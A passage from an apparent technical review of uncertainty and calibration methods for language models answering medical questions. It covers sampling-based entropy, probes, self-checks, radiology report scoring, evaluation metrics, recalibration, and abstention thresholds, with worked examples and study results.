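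The score applies to the question, not to any one answer. The entropy would still be 0.90 if the software showed the one answer in ten that supports pericarditis. The score also does not indicate whether the model lacks knowledge or the message lacks detail. *Mind the Ambiguity* (2026) includes a separate prompt that has the model rate the question's clarity from 0 to 1, and subtracts that rating from 1 to measure ambiguity. This rating is another form of stated confidence, so it carries the same risk of being uninformative.

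A cut-off for semantic entropy applies only to scores calculated with the same logarithm base. *Hallucination Filtering in Radiology Vision-Language Models Using Discrete Semantic Entropy* (Wienholt, Caselitz and colleagues, 2025) used base-10 logarithms and tried cut-offs of 0.3 and 0.6. In those units, the breathless patient scores 0.39, so the system would decline to answer at the 0.3 cut-off but answer at 0.6. In nats, the same patient scores about 0.90, so the system would wrongly decline at 0.6 as well.

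Comparing the answers can cost more than generating them. Wienholt and colleagues generated 15 answers to each question and checked every pair in both directions, for a total of 15 × 14 = 210 checks. With GPT-4o, the answers cost about $0.11 and the checks $0.61. Running the calls in parallel kept the wait to about six seconds. Comparing each answer with only one member of each group reduces the number of comparisons for the ten answers about the breathless patient from 45 to between 12 and 22, depending on their order.

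### Reading the model's internal values

With an open-weight model, a small program called a probe can estimate from the activations whether an answer is right. The simplest probe is a logistic regression,

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp[−(w · h + b)])

where h is the list of activations at one layer and training sets w and b. The trainer runs the model on a few hundred or a few thousand questions with known answers, saves h each time, and fits the probe to the right and wrong results. After that, a score costs almost nothing beyond the original answer.

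A probe can detect an error that the model repeats every time, if the model made similar errors on the probe's training questions. But a probe trained on one kind of question may fail on another. Farquhar and colleagues found that their probe did worse when the test questions came from a different collection, and questions about hospital patients will rarely resemble exam questions.

Probes can also learn to estimate semantic entropy from a single run, as *SEReDeEP* (2025) describes. This avoids repeated sampling but still misses errors the model makes consistently. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) combines the semantic entropy of ten samples with a probe for correctness, using a second logistic regression to weight the two.

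### Checking the answer in a second pass

A second call can ask whether the first answer was right. Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026), in *The Cost of Reasoning*, show the model its own answer, ask for "yes" or "no", and calculate

confidence = P(yes) / [P(yes) + P(no)]

This check takes two model calls and needs token probabilities. Farquhar and colleagues tested a more elaborate version whose prompt also includes the model's other sampled answers and up to 20 worked examples. Models tend to accept their own output, and a model that gave a wrong answer because of a false belief will probably also judge that answer correct. A different model can do the check instead, but this helps only if it does not make the same mistakes.

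Two-phase verification, which Wu, Yu and Zhou proposed, tries to get round this by hiding the answer at first:

1. The model answers and explains its reasoning step by step.
2. It writes a question that tests the factual claim in each step.
3. It answers each question without seeing the explanation.
4. It answers each question again, this time with the claim in front of it.
5. A small entailment model checks whether the two answers mean the same.

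uncertainty = (number of inconsistent statements) / (number of statements)

One explanation includes the statement that ringed sideroblasts, a type of abnormal red-cell precursor, are characteristic of iron overload. The test question is which condition these cells usually indicate. If the model answers "sideroblastic anaemia" the first time and "iron overload" after reading the statement, the statement counts as inconsistent. If two of five statements are inconsistent, the uncertainty is 0.4.

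Answering twice helps because two replies to the same question are easier to compare than a reply and a claim. An earlier method compared the first reply directly with the claim, which is hard because a free-standing reply often adds or omits details.

An explanation with five statements takes about a dozen model calls plus the entailment checks, but the method doesn't need token probabilities. If a model makes the same false claim in both phases, it will look consistent, and an explanation made up entirely of true statements can still lead to the wrong diagnosis. The method did only slightly better on average than the alternatives in the study, which used Llama 2 models that are now long out of date.

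### Near-synonyms and lists of diagnoses

Grouping by meaning is harder in medicine than in trivia. "Heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" belong together, but strict two-way entailment separates "pulmonary embolism" from "venous thromboembolism", which also covers clots in the leg, even though the first treatment is often the same. If three of the six embolism answers said "massive pulmonary embolism" and formed their own group, the entropy would rise from 0.90 to 1.31. Whether they should form a separate group depends on the decision being made, because a massive embolism may need clot-dissolving drugs at once.

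Grouping answers by meaning requires a rule for when two answers count as the same. *Agentic AI-based Framework for Mitigating Premature Diagnostic Handoff and Silent Hallucination* (2026) groups two diagnoses if an entailment model gives a probability of at least 0.7 that each one entails the other. *Calibrated?* (2026) instead gives a language model clinical instructions, such as to ignore differences in detail and separate incompatible plans, and accepts that there is no single correct grouping. It allows two drugs of the same class to share a group, which works for a question about the type of treatment, but not when the patient is allergic to one of the drugs. A user should write down the grouping rule for each task and have a clinician check a sample of the groups.

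The *Agentic AI-based Framework* asks for a list of possible diagnoses in each sample, pools all the labels and divides their entropy by the maximum for that number of groups. If every sample gives the same three diagnoses, each gets a third of the labels, so the uncertainty is 1, the highest possible, even though the model was perfectly consistent. Scoring only the first diagnosis on each list, or comparing whole lists, would avoid this.

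### Word-sequence entropy

Only a few words in a sentence-length answer carry the medical content. *Word-Sequence Entropy* (Wang, Duan et al., 2024) found that irrelevant words and irrelevant answers accounted for most of the measured uncertainty on one set of medical questions. Its method gives more weight to the relevant words and answers.

First, the software removes one word at a time from each sampled answer and measures how similar the meaning stays. Two small language models rate the similarity, and the lower rating counts. A word's relevance is 1 minus that rating. The weighted uncertainty of an answer is then

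U = Σ relevance(word) × [−ln P(word)]

In the answer "The most likely diagnosis is pulmonary embolism", the word "likely" might have a relevance of 0.02 and "embolism" 0.6. If the model gave "likely" a probability of 40% and "embolism" 90%, the two words would add 1.02 to the ordinary entropy but only 0.08 to the weighted entropy. If the probabilities were swapped, the two words would still add 1.02 to the ordinary entropy, but they would add 0.55 to the weighted entropy because the model would be less certain about the diagnosis.

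Next, the method gives credit to answers that resemble the others. It converts each U back into a probability, p = e^−U, and calculates

word-sequence entropy = (1/K) · Σᵢ −ln[pᵢ + (1/d) · Σⱼ Sᵢⱼ · pⱼ]

Here K is the number of answers (five in the study), Sᵢⱼ is the similarity between answers i and j, the inner sum covers all the other answers, and d is a constant that sets the weight given to agreement.

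The method needs token probabilities for the five answers and a similarity check for every word and every pair of answers. Neither similarity model had medical training, and Wang and colleagues note that such models can rate every shortened answer as nearly unchanged, so no word stands out. Using the lower of the two models' ratings reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it. Wang and colleagues tested the method only on language models with about 7 billion parameters, all of which are now old.

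### Answers with many claims

A single uncertainty score for a page of advice is of little use when the dose is wrong and the other 19 statements are right. Farquhar and colleagues handle long text by splitting it into factual claims. For each claim, a model writes questions that the claim would answer, and the original model answers each question three more times. The claim's score is the average semantic entropy over its questions, with the original claim included among the answers. They tested this on 150 claims from biographies, not on medical text. Scoring 20 claims with two questions each requires generating 120 new answers, then grouping the answers by meaning.

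Regenerating the page and comparing sentences does not work well, because the second version may cover the same facts in a different order, which would raise the uncertainty score.

A yes-or-no mark loses information when an answer is only partly right. For example, "Pulmonary embolism, treat with antibiotics" has the right diagnosis but a dangerous plan. Bani-Harouni and colleagues instead give each whole report a quality score between 0 and 1. A confidence of 60% then means an expected quality of 0.6, which could mean that the report has some wrong findings or that it is either perfect or poor. For clinical decisions, scoring the diagnosis, treatment and urgency separately is safer.

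### Radiology reports and images

Radiology has gone furthest with scores for single sentences. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Consistency-Based Uncertainty Quantification for Factuality in Radiology Report Generation*, generate one report to show the radiologist and T more from the same X-ray for comparison. The uncertainty of the whole report is

U(report) = (1/T) · Σ [1 − GREEN(report, resampled report)]

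For a single sentence, a program called RadGraph extracts the body parts and findings, and labels each finding as present, absent or uncertain. Then

U(sentence) = (1/T) · Σ [1 − (items also in the resampled report) / (items in the sentence)]

"Small left pleural effusion" (fluid around the lung) has four items. If six of ten resampled reports contain all four items and the other four reports contain only two, the uncertainty is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. Comparing each of the T resampled reports only with the original takes T comparisons, far fewer than comparing every pair. The method also avoids general entailment models, which often miss fine distinctions in radiology.

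The formula ignores how the items connect. A resampled report that says "small right pleural effusion" and "left lung clear" also contains "small", "left", "pleural" and "effusion", so the sentence would look fully supported even though the effusion is on the other side. Checking which finding each item belongs to would catch this.

*RadFlag* (Zhang, Sambara and colleagues, 2024) also flags doubtful statements by resampling, and needs no access to the model beyond its temperature setting. *Trust It or Not* (2021) varied its outputs by randomly switching off parts of the network, which a user of a hosted model cannot do. Bani-Harouni and colleagues trained a second version of their model to state its confidence after every sentence, so a single run is enough.

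*UR²-MLLM* (2026) extracts phrases of diagnostic uncertainty from real reports to train a model for report writing. These phrases are different from confidence scores. "Possible small effusion" may be exactly the right description of an unclear image, and a model can assign that description high confidence. The hedges a model learns from radiologists therefore do not show the reader how often the model is wrong.

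Images add errors that resampling will not reveal, since the model may misread the same shadow every time. In one failure in the study by Wienholt and colleagues, the model confidently gave the wrong answer, "noncontrast MRI", and the entropy filter did not catch it.

### Models that reason before they answer

After long reasoning, the probability of the final token is a poor measure of uncertainty, because the reasoning usually already contains the answer. If the last line of reasoning is "so this is a pulmonary embolism", the model gives the next token a probability close to 1, even if the diagnosis is wrong. Welch and colleagues call this implicit answer conditioning.

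The probability a user wants averages over all the ways the reasoning could have gone:

P(answer | question) = Σ P(reasoning | question) × P(answer | question, reasoning)

A single run gives only the probability of an answer given that run's reasoning. Suppose a model is run ten times on the same case. In six runs, its reasoning leads to pulmonary embolism, and it then gives that diagnosis a probability of 99%. In the other four, it rules the diagnosis out. The average probability over the ten runs is about 60%, but any one of the six would give 99%.

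Welch and colleagues tested open models on images, mostly non-medical ones. Reasoning usually made the answers more accurate but made token probabilities worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. In one example, the model misread a length as 3 inches instead of 2, and its confidence rose as its reasoning approached the wrong number. Agreement across ten runs stayed reliable and often improved, while the yes-or-no self-check gave mixed results.

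Ten runs of long reasoning take a lot of compute, so several groups try to get a score from a single run. *Recurrent Confidence Chain* (2026) carries token confidences forward from step to step instead of reading only the last token. *ChainUQ* (2026) estimates confidence in the conclusion from the model's internal values, then adjusts it for how consistent the reasoning is. *Taking the PULSE of Medical Reasoning* (2026) uses a probe to score each step. To test whether the probe was only picking up words like "might" and "unclear", the study removed every step that contained such a word. The probe's ranking ability on MedMCQA questions barely changed, from 0.746 to 0.744.

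These three methods need token probabilities or internal values. *Probability is Not Enough* (2026) proposes a score based on counting "divergent tokens" and includes a version for models that return only text. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* reports that a model's stated confidence can become less inflated if it first checks its own reasoning for flaws. *From Passive Metric to Active Signal*, a survey by Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), describes systems that also use the score to decide, while the model is still working, whether to correct a step or look something up.

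### Choosing a method

For a hosted model that reasons at length, repeated sampling is the safest default, scored by agreement when answers come from a fixed list and by semantic entropy when they are short free text. When the model answers directly from a list, token probability offers the best balance of usefulness and computation. A probe is worth the effort only for a hospital that runs its own model and has several hundred checked answers about its own patients.

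| Access | Type of answer | Cost per question | Method | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | Any | 1 call | Stated confidence | Nearly always high |
| Text only | Choice from a list | About 10 calls | Agreement | Misses repeated errors |
| Text only | Short free text | 10 to 15 calls, plus grouping | Semantic entropy from shares | Misses repeated errors; depends on grouping |
| Text only | Answer with an explanation | About 12 calls for 5 statements, plus checks | Two-phase verification | Checks the explanation, not the conclusion |
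| Text only | Long advice | 100 calls or more | Semantic entropy for each claim | Cost |
| Text only | Radiology report | One extra report per comparison | Sentence-level comparison | Can miss a finding that changes sides |
| Token probabilities | Choice from a list, no long reasoning | 1 call | Probability of the option | Too high, especially after reasoning |
| Token probabilities | Any | 2 calls | Yes-or-no self-check | Model accepts its own errors |
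| Token probabilities | Sentence-length free text | 5 calls, plus similarity checks | Word-sequence entropy | Similarity models lack medical training |
| Internal values and checked answers | Any | 1 call, after training | Probe | Fails on unfamiliar questions |
| Ability to train the model | Radiology report | 1 call, after training | Trained stated confidence | Depends on the quality score used in training |

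## Checking whether the score can be trusted

To check a confidence score, testers compare it with the model's results on questions with known answers. Researchers mostly use three measures, and a score can do well on one and badly on another.

### Calibration error, the Brier score and ranking ability

Suppose a model answers 200 questions and attaches one of three confidence scores to each answer:

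| Confidence | Answers | Right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 100 | 80 | 80% |
| 75% | 60 | 42 | 70% |
| 55% | 40 | 20 | 50% |

Calibration error measures how far the scores are from the share of answers that were right. The usual version, expected calibration error (ECE), sorts the answers into groups with similar confidence and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

ECE = Σ (answers in group / all answers) × |share right − average confidence|

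Here that is 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.10, so the model's confidence is off by 10 percentage points on average.

The Brier score is the average squared distance between the confidence p and the result y, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier score = Σ (p − y)² / N

A right answer given with 95% confidence adds 0.0025 to the sum, and a wrong one adds 0.9025. The total for the 200 answers is 41.1. Dividing that by 200 gives a Brier score of 0.21, where a lower score is better.

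Ranking ability (AUROC) is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The 142 right and 58 wrong answers make 8,236 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has the higher score in 3,880 pairs and ties in 2,756, so the AUROC is (3,880 + 1,378) / 8,236 = 0.64. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

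The next table compares this score with three others for the same 200 answers:

| Score | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.64 |
| 80%, 70% and 50% instead of 95%, 75% and 55% | 0 | 0.19 | 0.64 |
| 71% for every answer | 0 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| 99% for right answers, 98% for wrong ones | 0.28 | 0.28 | 1.00 |

If the model is right 71% of the time, giving every answer a score of 71% is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone find the errors. Giving every right answer 99% and every wrong answer 98% separates them perfectly, but a doctor who saw "98%" would trust a wrong answer.

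The Brier score reflects both properties, but it also depends on how often the model is right. If every answer gets a score of 50%, the Brier score is 0.25 regardless of accuracy. If every answer gets the model's overall accuracy A as its score, the Brier score is A × (1 − A). In the example, that is 0.71 × 0.29 = 0.21, so the original scores did no better than giving every answer a score of 71%. Few of the medical studies make this comparison, and some of their results look much weaker beside this baseline.

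### Recalibration

If a score is consistently too high, a tester can correct it without touching the model. In the example, this means replacing 95% with 80%, 75% with 70% and 55% with 50%. For scores that can take any value, a common method fits two numbers, a and b, to the log-odds, ln[p / (1 − p)]:

new log-odds = a + b × old log-odds

With a = 0 and b = 0.5, 95% becomes 81%, 75% becomes 63% and 55% becomes 53%. As long as b is positive, higher old scores become higher new scores, so the order of the answers and the AUROC stay the same. Recalibration can make the score believable, but it cannot help detect errors that the original score missed.

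The tester has to fit the correction on one set of cases and check it on another. On the cases used for fitting, the calibration error can fall to zero simply because the tester copied the results into the scores. Those results are also uncertain. With 80 right answers out of 100, the 95% confidence interval for the true share of right answers runs from about 71% to 87%.

A correction may also fail on kinds of questions or groups of patients it wasn't fitted on. Fitting a separate correction for each specialty can help, and it can change the overall ranking, because the same score of 80% might become 75% in cardiology and 85% in dermatology.

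### Stated confidence is usually too high

Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, gave six models 100 MedMCQA questions from each of 20 specialties. Each model answered, then saw its answer again and rated it from 0 to 100. Han, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases*, gave four models 94 quiz cases with ultrasound and other images, and asked for an answer and a confidence together. Three models were in both studies:

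| Model | Exam accuracy | Exam ECE | Ultrasound accuracy | Ultrasound ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 89% | 0.06 | 49% | 0.34 |
| GPT-5 | 91% | 0.06 | 67% | 0.18 |
| GPT-4o | 86% | 0.13 | 44% | 0.47 |

The prompts and settings differed, so the comparison is rough. But the models' accuracy dropped sharply on the harder task, and their stated confidence evidently did not drop nearly as much. Good calibration on exam questions is therefore poor evidence of good calibration on scans. The makers of these models have all since released newer ones, which need their own tests.

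Even on exam questions, accuracy was a poor guide to calibration. Gemini 2.5 had the second-highest accuracy of the six models (90%) but the second-worst calibration error (0.094), because it was overconfident. The models' average calibration error ranged from 0.041 for questions about skin to 0.141 for social and preventive medicine.

Some of this error is due to chance. If a perfectly calibrated model gave 25 answers each at 65%, 75%, 85% and 95% confidence, its ECE on those 100 questions would average about 0.06. The models in the study probably gave mostly high scores, which reduces the effect, but the difference between Claude's 0.060 and GPT-5's 0.063 is too small to rank them. An ECE of 0.10 also does not necessarily mean confident errors in at least one in ten decisions, although Boie and colleagues write that it does. A model that always states 90% confidence and is always right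 has the same ECE.

They did not report AUROC, so their study can't show whether the lower scores went to the wrong answers. Where researchers have measured this, stated confidence has usually ranked answers poorly. Bentegeac and colleagues tested nine models on 2,522 MedQA questions in 2024, and the AUROC of stated confidence ranged from 0.51 for Microsoft's small Phi-3-Mini to 0.70 for GPT-4o. In the ultrasound study, it ranged from 0.53 for Gemini 3 Pro to 0.72 for GPT-5.

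### Does another score do better?

Token probability did much better in the test by Bentegeac and colleagues, with AUROCs from 0.70 to 0.87. For GPT-4o, 98% of the answers above the best cut-off were right, compared with 66% of those below it. The team chose the cut-off on the same questions, which makes it look slightly better than it is. The method was weaker for small models in Chinese, with an AUROC of 0.56 for Phi-3-Mini.

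The Brier scores, where lower is better, are less impressive. GPT-4o's token probabilities scored 0.09, only slightly better than the 0.098 from giving every answer 89%, the model's overall accuracy. Gemma 2 9B's scored 0.35, worse than the 0.25 from giving every answer 50%. Both models' token probabilities distinguished correct from incorrect answers well above chance, so recalibration might have improved their Brier scores a lot.

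Savage and colleagues (2025) compared stated confidence, token probability and agreement between 15 repeated answers. They used open-ended questions about diagnosis and treatment: 418 from MedQA, 105 written at Stanford and 200 case reports from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians graded the answers from GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Llama 3. Agreement was usually best at separating correct answers from incorrect ones. For diagnosis, its best AUROC was 0.77 with GPT-3.5, 0.79 with GPT-4, 0.77 with Llama 2 and 0.68 with Llama 3. The exceptions were diagnosis with Llama 3, where stated confidence did better, and treatment with Llama 2, where token probability did better.

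The method of measuring agreement also mattered. Measuring how similar the answers were in meaning gave the highest AUROCs, but nearly all the scores fell between 0.8 and 1, so they needed recalibration before anyone could read them as probabilities. Having GPT-4 count the matching answers gave slightly lower AUROCs but scores much closer to the actual accuracy. *Position Paper On Diagnostic Uncertainty Estimation from Large Language Models* (2024) objects that the tests used question-answering tasks, which differ from real health records.

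Testoni and Calixto (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, extended the comparison to ten open models and 1,810 questions. Their models wrote out a full answer before choosing an option. Semantic entropy, calculated from ten answers grouped by the chosen option, did best overall. This table sets some of their AUROCs beside those from the other studies:

| Model | Study | Stated confidence | Token probability | Repeated answers |
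|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Bentegeac and colleagues | 0.70 | 0.87 | – |
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | Testoni and Calixto | – | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| s1.1-32B | Testoni and Calixto | – | 0.74 | 0.86 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Han and colleagues | 0.53 | – | 0.79 |
| GPT-5 | Han and colleagues | 0.72 | – | 0.74 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Han and colleagues | 0.71 | – | 0.67 |
| GPT-4o | Han and colleagues | 0.60 | – | 0.58 |

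The token-probability results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies measured different things. Bentegeac and colleagues used the probability of a single letter, which the model chose without reasoning first. Testoni and Calixto averaged over every token in a long answer, and most of those tokens have little to do with whether the diagnosis is right. In the subtitle of *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models*, Gao, Myers and colleagues (2025) make the related objection that the probability of the next word is not the probability that a patient has a disease. Testoni and Calixto note that Gao and colleagues tested only a few models, all now outdated.

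Agreement across repeated answers has the best record in these studies, but other methods sometimes do better. In the ultrasound study, Claude's first stated confidence ranked its answers slightly better than agreement across 20 runs did. With 94 cases, the confidence intervals are about 0.2 wide, so only the large gap for Gemini is convincing. Repetition is also slow for models that reason at length. Ten consecutive GPT-5 runs took nearly 16 minutes per case on average, compared with 71 seconds for one run.

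Han and colleagues recommend a hybrid score, which multiplies the share of runs that chose an answer by the average confidence stated in those runs. If 12 of 20 runs choose A with an average confidence of 80%, A scores 0.6 × 80% = 48%. The hybrid had the highest AUROC for three of the four models, including 0.83 for Gemini. It also had the lowest calibration error for three of the four, partly because multiplying by a number below 1 lowers the scores, which helps whenever they are too high. The team devised the hybrid on the same 94 cases, so it still needs to be tested on new ones. Even with the hybrid, Claude's Brier score was 0.26 and GPT-4o's was 0.37, both worse than the 0.25 they would get if every answer were scored 50%.

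An alternative that needs only one run might work for models that show their reasoning. Testoni and Calixto counted the tokens, self-directed questions and uses of "Wait" in the reasoning, and fitted a regression on these counts to predict whether the answer was right. On the common specialties, its AUROC was 0.79 for DeepSeek-R1-70B and 0.77 for s1.1-32B. Its calibration error, 0.01 and 0.04, was lower than that of semantic entropy, but the comparison is unfair because the regression was fitted on 40% of the questions with their correct answers, which is a form of recalibration, while the semantic entropy scores were not recalibrated. Many commercial models also hide the reasoning that the method needs.

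### Results by specialty and type of question

Testoni and Calixto took half of their questions from six common specialties, such as cardiology and paediatrics, and half from five less common fields. They also sorted the questions into six types, including diagnosis, treatment and definitions.

The smallest model, Llama 3.2 3B, had the best ranking ability overall, significantly better than the runner-up, s1.1-32B (p = 0.03). In obstetrics and gynaecology, it ranked its answers better than any other model, although only 51% of them were right. Its calibration was among the worst. A weak model may rank its answers well because it makes many errors on easy questions, where its answers vary from run to run, while a strong model's remaining errors are the ones it makes consistently. AUROC therefore shows how well a score detects a given model's own errors, but not which model is safer.

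Bentegeac and colleagues, by contrast, found that ranking ability rose with accuracy. They measured token probability and stated confidence, so the benefit of a larger model may depend on which score is used.

Medical training did not reliably make a model's scores more trustworthy. Llama3-OpenBioLLM-70B, a model trained on medical text, was the most accurate on questions about procedures (72%) but had the worst calibration and ranking ability on them. More accurate models could be worse calibrated. In paediatrics, DeepSeek-R1-70B answered 89% correctly and Llama 3.1 70B answered 85%, but Llama had the better Brier score (p = 0.05).

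The scores generally separated right from wrong answers less well on harder types of question. Savage and colleagues likewise found that nearly every score did this better on questions about diagnosis than on questions about treatment. A hospital that wants advice on treatment shouldn't rely on a figure from a test of diagnosis, and a single average over all questions would hide the difference.

### Confidence as information arrives

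These studies all gave the model the whole case at once. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (Ren, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) instead revealed 583 cases in six steps, from a single sentence or exchange up to the full case. The cases came from DDXPlus (synthetic patients, rewritten as conversations), MediTOD (doctor-patient dialogues) and MedQA. Llama 3.1 and GPT-4.1 had to name a diagnosis at every step. The team tested 27 confidence methods on Llama. Eleven of these need only text, and the team tested those on GPT-4.1 as well.

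Accuracy rose fairly steadily as information arrived. GPT-4.1's average stated confidence rose too, and its correlation with accuracy was at least 0.98 in all three collections. However, each correlation rests on only six points, and correlation does not measure calibration. If accuracy rose from 10% to 60% and confidence from 90% to 95%, both in equal steps, the correlation would be exactly 1, but the model would still be far too confident at every step.

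Stated confidence separated right from wrong diagnoses better than the other kinds of score on the two dialogue collections, but it did poorly on MedQA, where agreement between answers did best. Token scores were just as inconsistent across datasets. With Llama, the entropy of the token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.77 on MedQA but 0.50 on DDXPlus, which is no better than guessing.

Ren and colleagues give plausible reasons for the failures. If a patient has mentioned only a fever, the model may answer "flu" every time because flu is common, so agreement is high even though a fever fits many diseases. Token scores can fail because the first token of a diagnosis makes the rest easy to predict. In one example, Llama wrongly diagnosed "anticholinergic toxicity", which it wrote as five tokens. The first had a low probability, but the other four were almost certain and raised the average to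 75%.

Their own method, MedConf, checks how much of the expected evidence the patient has supplied. The model names a diagnosis, looks up its typical symptoms in medical texts, and marks each symptom as supported, missing or contradicted. For a patient with stomach pain, nausea and a slight fever, the model proposed appendicitis but gave a confidence of only 30, because decisive symptoms were missing. On DDXPlus with Llama, MedConf's AUROC was 0.13 higher than the average of the 27 other methods. That average includes several methods close to guessing, so the gain over the best of them is smaller.

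Most of the exam-style tests found that repeated answers worked better than stated confidence, but that advantage may not carry over to a conversation in which the patient has said little. The benchmark tested only two models, both old, so a larger test would be worthwhile.

### Questions that expose overconfidence

Exam questions resemble text that models have seen many times. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* (Kim, Podlasek and colleagues, 2025) introduces mARC-QA, a set of 100 questions in which the familiar answer is wrong. One describes a patient on blood thinners, which usually points to a brain bleed, but the patient was born without a brain. Another concerns blood pressure in a patient whose limb has been amputated. OpenAI's o1 generated the claim that special cuffs can measure blood pressure on the forehead. Fifty-three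 of the questions include an option to seek more information.

Five physicians averaged 66%. The best of the tested models, all now old, were DeepSeek-R1 (52%), DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro (50% each), and o1 (48%). The team ran each question 15 times, changing the patient's age by a few days, and used agreement between the answers as the confidence score. All four were overconfident, and smaller models were more so. Repeated sampling again missed errors that a model makes every time.

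The questions are deliberately strange, so the error rates are a poor guide to performance in ordinary care. Current models may also do better. The physicians' results raise doubts about the answer key, because on 20 questions most of the five physicians chose an answer that the key marks as wrong. DeepSeek-R1 was consistently right on nine of those questions and consistently wrong on eight. Kim and colleagues argue that a flawed test would have produced inconsistent answers instead. But if the key were wrong, a model that always gave the right answer would also be marked as consistently wrong. They checked the eight questions that both the model and the physicians missed, and found no systematic flaws.

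MetaMedQA, which Griot and colleagues published in 2025, tests whether a model can recognise when it has no right answer to give. Some of its multiple-choice questions are missing the right option, and the model should choose "none of the above". Others are impossible to answer, and the model should say that it does not know. The test counts how often the model gives each of these responses correctly. All twelve models had serious weaknesses and gave confident answers even when the right option was absent.

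Ordinary exam questions always have a right answer, so a model that never abstains can be perfectly calibrated on them and still fail every unanswerable question. Patients' messages often leave out a fact needed to answer them, so testers should include some cases like this and report those results separately.

### Scoring judgement against a panel

Exams also score only the final answer. Managed Healthcare Executive's *Overcoming the overconfidence problem* (2026) describes a test of several models on 29 vignettes. The models usually reached the right final diagnosis but were much worse at listing the possible diagnoses and updating that list.

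Medical schools have long used script concordance tests to assess this kind of judgement. Each question gives a short case, a possible diagnosis and one new piece of information. The person rates how the information changes the likelihood of the diagnosis, from −2 (much less likely) to +2 (much more likely). A panel of experts answers the same question, and

credit = (panel members who gave this rating) / (panel members who gave the most popular rating)

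For example, a breathless woman may have a pulmonary embolism, and the new information is that she flew for 12 hours last week. Of ten experts, six choose +1, three choose +2 and one chooses 0. A model gets full credit for answering +1, 3/6 = 0.5 for +2, 1/6 ≈ 0.17 for 0, and no credit for a negative rating.

This suits cases where experts reasonably differ, and it would catch a model that becomes nearly certain on weak evidence. But it measures agreement with a panel, whose members can share a mistaken habit. If panels rarely choose −2 or +2, a model can also gain marks just by avoiding them. The test scores the model's judgement of the evidence, so it does not show whether a confidence score attached to its answers is calibrated.

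### What counts as correct when experts disagree

A model's measured calibration depends on who decides which answers are right. Suppose that on each of 100 questions, 60% of experts would choose treatment A and 40% treatment B. A model chooses A every time with 60% confidence. If the answer key follows the majority, all 100 answers are right and the calibration error is 0.40, which makes the model look badly underconfident. If the key instead follows one randomly selected expert for each question, about 60 of the same answers are right and the error is close to zero.

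Testers can avoid the problem by removing disputed questions, but then they don't check the score on the cases where doctors are most likely to want a second opinion. It is better to keep those questions, record how the experts split, and report the results for them separately.

A study in *Annals of Internal Medicine* shows that a high overall score can hide poor answers on disputed questions. Researchers at Ben-Gurion University and Clalit Health Services in Israel gave six models hundreds of scenarios based on Choosing Wisely, a campaign that lists tests and treatments of little value. *AI chatbots can identify unnecessary medical tests* (Swan, 2026) reports that the models advised against the unnecessary care in 94.6% of cases and wrongly advised against necessary care in only 0.6%. But they did worse on two tests that doctors disagree about, recommending an unneeded heart tracing in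 28.3% of answers about low-risk patients and an unneeded thyroid ultrasound in 42.8% of cases with small nodules found by chance. On identical cases, some models recommended unnecessary tests less than 10% of the time and others as much as 80%.

The researchers suggest that the models absorbed doctors' uncertainty from the medical literature. That fits the pattern, but the large differences between models mean that training or wording must matter too. Disagreement between several models may be a useful warning to users that the question is disputed, even if each model is confident.

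Models look worse when their recommendations are compared with physicians' choices. *Care recommendations by large language models were associated with higher healthcare costs* (Xi, 2026) reports that, across 200 cases, the tests and referrals that models recommended cost 3.2 times as much as those that physicians chose. This is compatible with the earlier result, because a model can avoid the tests on a well-known list and still order more than a doctor would in other cases. The higher cost also doesn't prove that the models were wrong, since the doctors may have ordered too little. In the NOHARM study, most of the models' severe errors were omissions.

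Sometimes the patient's later course can show whether a model's answer was right. In *Evaluating large language models for diagnostic reasoning from unstructured clinical narratives*, Dani, Prakash and colleagues (2026) asked eight older models which part of the brain a seizure came from, based only on a description of it. They used 1,269 descriptions linked to patients whose seizures had stopped after surgeons removed the suspected region, so the correct answers did not depend on a panel's opinion. The models had to divide 100% among seven regions, which allowed the team to check the probabilities as well as the top choice. However, this method covers only patients whose surgery worked, and the models' calibration may be worse for everyone else.

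## Withholding answers, offering several, and covering every patient group

A confidence score is useful only if a low score changes what happens next. The system can abstain, meaning it declines to answer and passes the case to a person, or it can offer several answers instead of one. Both options require someone to choose a cut-off, and a cut-off that works well on average may still fail a particular group of patients.

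### Setting a threshold

The simplest rule is to answer when the score reaches a threshold and abstain otherwise. If the score p is calibrated, the threshold follows from the costs. Suppose a wrong answer does L units of harm and passing the case to a doctor costs c units. Answering is better on average when

(1 − p) · L < c, or p > 1 − c / L

If a wrong answer is 20 times as bad as a referral, the system should answer only when its confidence is above 95%.

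A higher threshold means fewer errors among the answers but more cases left for people. Mariya (2026), in *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English*, measured this trade for two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Jais-adapted-7B, which its makers extended for Arabic. They answered 2,816 English questions from MedMCQA and 4,927 Arabic questions from a collection called MedAraBench. The confidence score was the gap between the model's two most probable options. This table shows the share of wrong answers when each model answered only the questions it was most confident about:

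| Questions answered | Qwen, English | Qwen, Arabic | Jais, English | Jais, Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 43.9% | 57.0% | 63.1% | 69.2% |
| 80% | 38.6% | 53.7% | 61.5% | 68.3% |
| 60% | 30.8% | 49.3% | 59.0% | 65.8% |
| 40% | 21.7% | 44.3% | 55.1% | 63.4% |
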